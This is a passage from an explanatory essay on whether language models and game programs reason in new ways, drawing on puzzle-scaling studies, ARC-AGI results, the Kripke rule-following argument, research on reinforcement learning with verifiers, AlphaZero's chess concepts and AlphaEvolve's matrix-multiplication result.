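A problem can also become unfamiliar because it is larger than usual. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

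On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they could have written more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than about five in the river puzzle. The researchers thought this might be because large river puzzles are rare on the web.

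Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that part of the collapse came from the test. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, yet the study counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen also pointed out that listing the moves for a large tower exceeds a model's output limit, and that models sometimes ended the list early because the pattern was clear. When he asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one.

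The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable is decisive for those puzzles, but the output limit explains less of the drop in accuracy. A ten-disc puzzle takes 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, which fits easily within the 64,000 tokens that most of the models had, yet accuracy was already near zero at that size. A small, steady error rate could explain much of the drop. If a model gets each move right 99.5 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it finishes a seven-disc puzzle 53 percent of the time and a ten-disc puzzle 0.6 percent of the time. Accuracy would appear to collapse suddenly even though the model's method had not changed. A steady error rate would not explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

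Lawsen's programs are weak evidence of originality, because textbooks have printed the solution to the Tower of Hanoi for decades. But the programs show that a model that can't carry out a thousand steps one by one may still be able to state the rule that produces them.

### Puzzles invented for the test

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge, the amount of experience it had, and how much the new tasks differ from that experience. If two systems play a game equally well, the one that needed less practice and prior knowledge is more intelligent by this definition.

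Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test performance on unfamiliar tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. In one published puzzle, the grids contain green lines on a black background. The black cells that green completely encloses turn yellow, and the rest stay black. The solver has to work out this rule from the examples, and every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles require prior knowledge only of basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the hidden test puzzles are not on the web.

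Language models did poorly for years on the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024 a preview of o3 scored 87.5 percent using a very large amount of computation. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, May 2025) describes a harder set, with puzzles that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. The released version of o3 scored 3 percent on it. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

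ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1 percent. According to the same ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent eight months later on the standard set-up and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The model was the same in both runs, so the 30-point difference is due at least as much to how the test connected the model to the games as to what the model could work out.

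Some of this progress probably comes from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize publishes examples so that developers can prepare, and OpenAI told the organization that the o3 preview had trained on 75 percent of the public training set for ARC-AGI-1. A company can also generate millions of puzzles in the same style and check the answers automatically. Models may score low on each new version of the benchmark because part of their skill was specific to the previous format, but also because the designers chose new tasks that existing models failed.

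However, practice on the format cannot give a model the answers. To score 95.8 percent on hidden puzzles, a model has to work out rules it has not been shown, from two or three examples each. Those rules are new combinations of known ideas, so these results contradict the moderate version of the claim. Chollet's own question, how efficiently the models acquired the skill, can't be answered until developers disclose how much practice they gave them.

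Results on other new puzzles also depend on how long a model works. *A2RBench* (2026) describes automatically generated reasoning tasks, some with familiar symbols swapped for others. On 108 of these tasks, GPT-5 solved 38 percent. The newer GPT-5.4 solved only 23 percent, but it used less than a third as many tokens. A low score may reflect a short attempt as much as a lack of ability.

### Whether a finite test can show that a model has learned a rule

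Even a perfect score doesn't establish which rule a model has learned. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) traces this problem to the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke imagined a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, and the person's past answers don't show which rule they were following.

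A test of a language model also yields only a finite list of answers. If a model gets 1,000 randomly chosen sums right, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on sums drawn the same way is below about 0.3 percent. But if all the sums used numbers below 57, the test doesn't measure accuracy on larger numbers, and a model that had learned quus instead of addition would pass. Even if the test included a few larger numbers, a model could pass by learning a similar rule that differs from addition only above the new maximum.

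Barman and colleagues recommend checking whether a model can state a rule and keep applying it as the cases become less familiar. They gave ten open models 214 school problems. One is to find the daily income of someone who produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest at $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then use its own formula on a matching problem about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks.

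Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored almost the same, 91.6 and 90.2 percent, when they solved the second problem directly. When they had to use the formula they had written, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 percent. With much larger quantities, these scores fell to 43.5 and 30.4 percent. Qwen3-32B had written the correct formula for 191 problems, but with the larger quantities it calculated the right answer for only 90 of them.

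In another test, Barman and colleagues spelled out a procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked the models to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but followed the procedure in only 24 of those cases. A correct answer is poor evidence that a model used the procedure it was given. On 35-digit sums, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 39 percent.

Barman and colleagues infer that models have not mastered abstraction (forming a general rule from particular cases) or recursion (applying a rule repeatedly to its own results). Their results support this for the open models they tested, which had at most 70 billion parameters and no calculator. Kripke's argument applies equally to machines and to a child who has done a few hundred sums. It resembles the regression example, in which many curves pass through the same five points. Kripke answered that a community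 keeps correcting how its members apply a rule. A benchmark is a fixed record, so it does not provide this continuing correction.

People who understand addition can still lose track in a long sum, so a model's errors don't necessarily show that it lacks an ability. They show that it did not solve those items with that prompt, that amount of reasoning and those tools. The prompt can make a large difference, as when GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose sharply after it was given 16 examples. To establish that a model lacks an ability, testers have to vary these conditions and rule out faulty items, such as a river-crossing puzzle with no solution.

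As with the small models trained from scratch, success on tasks that are verifiably new is more conclusive than failure. Testers can judge how widely an ability applies more easily when they can see the method. For example, if a model writes a short program for addition, they can read the program and prove that it works for numbers of any length, but if the model answers sums directly, they can only keep trying larger numbers.

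## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Many of the models in the previous section had gone through reinforcement learning after learning to predict text. Since 2025, researchers have debated whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

### Learning from checked attempts

The debate is mostly about training with a verifier, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The most common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

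1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the weights so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely, with a limit on how far one step can go.

The comparison in the third step gives each attempt a number called its advantage. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, write it as

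Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a right answer that includes a pointless detour reinforces the detour too. Training separates the useful steps from the rest only over many repetitions.

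If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every advantage is then zero, and the rewards do not change the weights at all. The same happens when all eight succeed, but there the model has little left to learn. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is mixed with probability

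1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight attempts, this probability is 99 percent for p = 0.5, 15 percent for p = 0.02, and 0.08 percent for p = 0.0001. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, which is a serious limit if the aim is to go beyond what it can already do.

### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers let a model try each problem many times to find out which problems it can solve at all. They report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 2 percent chance per attempt becomes 28 percent over 16 attempts, 73 percent over 64 and 99.4 percent over 256.

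The ranking of two models can reverse as k, the number of attempts per problem, grows. Suppose model A has a 2 percent chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems, while model B has a 90 percent chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, B solves 54 on average and A solves 2. With 256 attempts, A solves about 99 and B solves 60.

A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that this many failures show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of success on each attempt is below about 1.2 percent.

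### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the present debate by making this comparison for open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did clearly better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models they were trained from caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

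They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives percentages solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
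| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps helped almost equally on both sets. After that, most of the improvement was on the training problems, while the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts slowly fell on both sets.

The results on individual problems are similar. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, the base model solved 23 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved all but one of these.

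Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model faster at finding solutions it could already reach but adds no new reasoning. They contrast it with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were given.

The base model catches up less consistently than they suggest. On MATH500, an easier collection of problems, models trained with the six algorithms they compared scored 96.4 to 97.4 percent at 256 attempts, slightly above the base model's 96.2 percent.

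The base model could also have reached some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 percent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the written reasoning for the hardest problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases on AIME, and in 24 of 25 on school arithmetic. The programming results are stronger evidence against guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

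Later work on a smaller model supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school arithmetic problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly taught it to format its answers correctly, and longer training modestly improved its reasoning.

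Training can make a model lose correct methods that it rarely uses. A correct method that it frequently uses turns up in many groups and becomes more probable with each reward. Because probabilities must add up to one, rarer correct methods become less probable, and they may not turn up in any group to be rewarded themselves. Kim and colleagues call this distribution sharpening, and in October 2026 they were still proposing ways to reduce it.

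### Tasks on which the starting model fails

The best-known contrary result in 2025 came from ProRL, a method by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia for training models much longer than usual. The method penalises a model for drifting from a reference copy, and periodically resets that reference so that the model can keep learning. They reported that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way could solve puzzles that its starting model could not.

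In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared ProRL models with their starting model question by question, giving each model up to thousands of attempts. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to play down its success. On three kinds of puzzle, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts tested. Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of the trained model solved 48 that the starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

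Those totals leave out large practical gains. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model was right 96 percent of the time at the first attempt, compared with 12 percent before training, though both models reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, it scored 28 percent with one attempt, compared with 4 percent for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 percent and the starting model scored 40 percent. On AIME 2024, the starting model scored 93.3 percent with 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3 percent for the ProRL model. This result deserves less weight because that many random guesses would include the right number for almost every problem, so the starting model's lead may only mean that its wrong answers were more varied.

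ProRL's starting model had already trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that had gone through reinforcement learning, so it was not strictly a base model. Some of the abilities it had before ProRL may therefore have come from DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a cleaner test, a set of programming tasks called DELTA. Some of the tasks come from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either. In the family of puzzles they studied most, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

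A 4-billion-parameter model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02 percent. Ordinary training on 742 similar puzzles did not improve the model, as the advantage formula predicts.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit. Each program had to pass several test cases, and for about 100 steps the reward was the share it passed. Attempts that all failed could now earn different rewards, so the advantages were no longer zero. This alone produced almost no fully correct programs. When they switched back to the strict reward, the model improved suddenly after about 450 steps of near-failure and ended up solving close to 100 percent of the problems.

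This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model well past what it could do before, because nobody showed the model a solution. However, training needed a verifier that could give credit for partly right answers, and partial credit failed completely on a harder family of puzzles. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they called for a similar method. Practising on pattern-matching puzzles worked, but practising on equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers did not.

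### Joining skills

DELTA also measures how far a learned skill transfers, along three axes based on Boden's kinds of creativity. The model learned to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball, training separately on six kinds of scene, such as a rotating container or added gravity. It scored 70 to 85 percent on the basic level.

- On harder versions of the same scenes, it scored 50 to 75 percent at the next level, 15 to 50 at the one after, and single digits at the hardest.
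- On pairs of features it had never practised together, it scored 60 to 70 percent, up from almost zero before training.
- On special cases, such as a ball that repeats its path perfectly, it stayed near zero.

The second result is clear evidence of new combinations. Sun and colleagues treat the third as a failure to discover a new kind of solution, but it is an odd test of that because a fully correct simulator would handle a repeating path like any other. Small inaccuracies in the programs may explain the failure as much as missing ideas do.

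Combining skills was harder in mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark from some of the same researchers, models often scored above 69 percent on two separate skills after training but usually failed on problems that needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because two pieces of code can simply be merged, whereas a proof may need a new idea to connect its parts.

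In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated the ability to combine skills. They invented functions that transform strings of letters and used ordinary text prediction to teach a model what each one does. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. It learned to solve combinations it had not practised, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training by text prediction on the same data had none of these effects.

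The training problems had to involve combining functions. When Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on single functions only, the model became very good at those but still could not chain them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the same asymmetry, in which practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills more dependably than practice on separate skills improves the combined tasks.

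A later paper, *Select and Improve* (2026), reports a less favourable result. Reinforcement learning extended a model from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part problems. Without them it did not improve, although it had every separate skill. The zero-advantage problem may explain the difference. If a model sometimes solves a two-step chain by itself, training can reinforce those successes, but a model that starts on five-step chains may never succeed.

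*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments that could reconcile the two camps. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when earlier training had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Yue and colleagues tested mostly standard mathematics and programming, which the base models had already trained on heavily, while Sun and Yuan and their colleagues used invented tasks. This explanation fits most of the results, though it is easier to tell which problems are at that edge after a training run than before it.

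### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues built their June 2026 method around that edge. They took five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem. They then sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took, calling a problem "Frontier" if it took more than 32 attempts and "Beyond" if all 256 failed.

A stronger model then wrote solutions to a few problems near the limit of what the smaller model could solve. These solutions included a check halfway through and a look at an alternative approach. The smaller model trained on them, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning on problems chosen to suit its level. Cai and colleagues ran this cycle three times, each time measuring again which problems the model could solve.

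The new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gains varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 73.6 to 88.0 percent on MATH500 but stayed at 20.0 percent on AIME 2025. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly better than the new method on two of the three tests.

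The teacher's help supports part of Yue and colleagues' argument. They had found that distillation extends what a model can solve, and here too the first successful methods for the hardest problems came from outside the model. But each model received only 60 to 103 teacher solutions over the three cycles, for about 1,950 training problems, and it improved on test problems that the teacher had not solved for it. The teacher may have supplied a way of working, such as checking a result before going on, which reinforcement learning then made habitual.

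We don't know how much each part contributed, because Cai and colleagues did not test a model trained only on the teacher's solutions. Some of the starting scores also look too low. They report that Qwen3-8B scored 0 percent on AIME 2024 with one attempt, while a study from October 2026 measured 20 percent for the base version of the same model. If the model was running out of space or presenting its answers badly, part of the gain could come from fixing those problems.

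### Changing one token in twenty-five

In the October study *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined where in an answer training helps. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.00 to 19.32 percent.

They then generated answers using both versions. At each position, they compared the token each model ranked most likely. If the tokens matched, the base model continued as usual. If the tokens differed, the trained model's token was added to the answer, and the base model continued from there. The tokens differed at only about 4 percent of positions, yet this hybrid scored 18.44 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from training (with a 95 percent interval from 77 to 109).

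The first borrowed word was always "Alright", the word that began the trained model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with "Alright" and gave it no further help, it scored 13.23 percent, which recovered 35 percent of the gain. That share is rough, because the base model's own score varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 percent from run to run, and adding the next word of the same opening, to make "Alright, I", lowered the score to 11.61 percent.

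The word's effect probably comes from making the text resemble a patient, spoken-aloud solution rather than a hurried calculation. One everyday word contains no mathematics, so this part of the gain fits the view that training brings out abilities the model already has.

The later choices contributed more, and simple rules could not replace them. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.74 percent. They also tried inserting "Wait", which the trained model often used before checking its work, but forcing it at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.48 percent. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Wait" made up less than 3 percent.

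Interventions at a small share of positions can still contribute a lot. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4 percent is about 250 interventions per answer. A strong chess player who corrected one in 25 of a weak player's moves could turn a losing game into a win, but this would not show that the weak player already knew how to win. The experiment does show that the base model can carry out nearly all the steps of a good solution when something else makes the important choices.

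The hybrid also kept more variety than the trained model. The table shows the percentage of the 120 problems solved in a separate, larger run.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The base model catches up with the trained model at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the hybrid stays ahead of both. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model and just short of significant over the base model. The choices that training taught therefore helped more than the trained model's own pass@256 suggests. Zhang and colleagues point out that this does not prove training created solutions the base model could never have written.

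### What "already in the base model" means

No experiment could prove that if "never" is taken literally. A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so any finite text has some chance of appearing. This is true even of a model with random weights. If such a model chose evenly among 50,000 tokens, it would write a particular 500-token proof about once in 10²³⁴⁹ attempts. In this sense every proof is "already in" every model, whatever the model has learned.

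Yue and colleagues acknowledge the point and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, few enough for anyone to run. Wu and colleagues make the idea precise by calling a problem accessible only if the chance of success per attempt exceeds a stated threshold. Whether training "creates" an ability then depends on the threshold. With any reasonable threshold, the 29 arithmetic problems were accessible before training, but the Manufactoria puzzles were not.

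Small changes in probability can add up to a large change in ability. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model takes each one with probability 0.1, so that it succeeds once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the model will succeed 35 percent of the time. Training could not begin with the ten-step problem, because every attempt in every group would fail. It could begin with problems that need one or two of the steps, where the model succeeds once in 10 or 100 attempts, and work upwards. The model would then learn a new combination of steps it could already take, much like the chains of functions that Yuan and colleagues tested.

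An ability can also be present in a more concrete sense, as a strategy stored in the model. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, studied tasks that can be solved in several ways, such as sorting and finding a path through a grid. They found that they could read information about the solution strategy from a model's internal values before any further training. This is better evidence of a stored strategy than one lucky success among thousands of attempts, but so far it covers only simple tasks with known methods.

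Which side is right has limited bearing on the larger question of novelty. If a base model can solve an unfamiliar competition problem once in 100 attempts, then predicting text has already taught it to solve a problem it has not seen. Yue and colleagues' results would then mean that the ability came from this earlier training, not that the model lacks it. The difference between one success in 100 and one in two is still large in practice, because someone has to pick out the right answer. A verifier can do that in mathematics and programming, but most other work has no such check.

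### From small open models to frontier training

These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used models with 8 billion or fewer. Many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. The leading companies train much larger models for longer, on more varied problems, and publish few details.

The advantage formula is the same for models of any size, so a large model trained with it also learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails. But a stronger base model fails every attempt on fewer problems, and a company can afford larger groups of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a group of 8 contains a success 0.08 percent of the time and a group of 1,000 about 10 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration, and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit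 they found. Their models received one score per answer and could not revise it, whereas current systems often run code, read the error and try again.

Better models may also lose fewer solvable problems. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, two 14-billion-parameter models each lost 23 questions, while one gained 8 and the other gained 16. Those models had different starting points and training methods, so size may not be the reason.

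Researchers would need the version of a frontier model from before reinforcement learning to repeat Yue and colleagues' test on it, and companies rarely release that version. The results on small models therefore cannot settle how much of a frontier model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. They do show that reinforcement learning can sometimes take a language model beyond what it could practically do before. Programs that learn games without human data had already shown that the method is not limited to what a system could do before training, and reasoning models have since found proofs that no person had written.

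## Self-play and program search: new strategies and exploitable gaps

In self-play, a game program produces its own data by playing against itself, whereas a regression fits a fixed table of data. The program chooses moves, the rules determine who won, and the results become training data for the next version. In program search, the system proposes computer programs, a test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. The rules or the test act as the verifier, as in the reward training of language models.

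### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one at Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo.

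Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, explains on Google Arts & Culture that this was the program's own estimate of the chance that a player would choose it. AlphaGo had first learned from expert games which moves people tend to play. A program that only imitated human play would therefore almost never have made this move.

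AlphaGo also had a second network, which predicted the winner from a position, and a search that tried out possible continuations. The search repeatedly picked the move with the highest value of roughly

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the first network gives it, N is the number of trials from the position, n is the number that began with this move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1, every ordinary move wins 50 percent of its trials, and an unusual move with P = 0.0001 wins 55 percent. If untried moves start with the same estimate as the rest, the unusual move gets its first trial after about 10,000 others. Nearly all later trials then go to it, because its better results outweigh its low probability. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, similarly infers that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value.

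Most terrible moves are just as unlikely, so AlphaGo's achievement was to find an unlikely move that was good. People can do this too. Google DeepMind gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win it. Both moves were new combinations within fixed rules, and Hassabis writes that true invention would require something more, such as inventing a game as deep as Go.

### Learning from the rules alone

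AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero started with random play and no human games. According to Hassabis, it mastered chess within hours, beat the best specialised chess programs of the time, and found interesting new strategies even though people had already analysed the game heavily with computers.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar training loop in KataGo, an open-source Go program. The network suggests moves, and a search that looks ahead usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search chose and to predict the winner. The next search starts from better suggestions, so it can find even better moves.

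In each round of self-play, AlphaZero still fits a curve, but to new and better data. AlphaZero is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a learned system can only extend patterns in what people have done. People did supply the rules, the network's design and the search method. The rules of chess also determine the value of every position in principle, so AlphaZero only had to work out their consequences, without measuring anything in the world.

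### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's network that strong players could learn from examples. People might have nothing to learn from its games if it had only calculated further than they do.

They treated a concept as a direction v in the space of the network's internal values. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line from the same search. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the internal values at the same depth in the two lines, the direction had to satisfy

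v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every depth they compared. Among the directions that passed, they chose one that used as few of the internal values as possible. Such a direction marks something that increases when AlphaZero follows its plan.

Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar. To test for usefulness, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each remaining direction more accurately than patterns from human games. They removed the 27.1 percent that failed.

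Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

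Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51, or from 25 to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The study had no comparison group that studied other positions, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect odd-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players at this level are less open to it, and they call the study a proof of concept.

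In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king. White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and keep the better position, although this trade is normally bad and would have lost without the pawn's advance.

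This comes closer to a new concept than anything in the earlier experiments. The novelty filter resembles the definition of a new concept, an idea not expressible in the old terms, but it is less strict. A direction passed if human games reconstructed it less well, even if they could still reconstruct it in part. Schut and colleagues also say that the concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that break with human principles. It is safer to call them new combinations, though world champions had missed them.

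### Searching for programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies search with a verifier to computer code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how a user starts it with a statement of the problem and a simple first program. The user also usually provides the evaluator, a program that scores each attempt. The system then repeats a loop, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out:

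1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and builds a prompt from them.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The system compiles and runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, where they can serve as starting points later.

The database also preserves variety so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach. It may keep several separate populations, or the best program of each length as well as the best overall. Unlike AlphaZero's network, the language model does not have to change during the loop, because the better programs accumulate in the database.

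One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a new way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The textbook method uses 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The reduction compounds when a program splits larger matrices into blocks and applies the method at each level. For 1,024×1,024 matrices there are five levels, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so AlphaEvolve's method uses about 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

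The language model improved a program that searched numerically for the 48 products, rather than writing them out itself. Anyone can expand the products algebraically to confirm that they give the right answer for all matrices, not just those in a finite test.

Scoring after each change also answers part of Felin's objection that useful combinations are too rare to find. Suppose a better program needs five particular changes, and each appears in about one of every 1,000 proposals. Finding all five in the same proposal would take about 10¹⁵ proposals. Finding them one at a time, and keeping each one, would take about 5,000. This works only if each change raises the score by itself, much like the partial credit that got training started on the Manufactoria puzzles.

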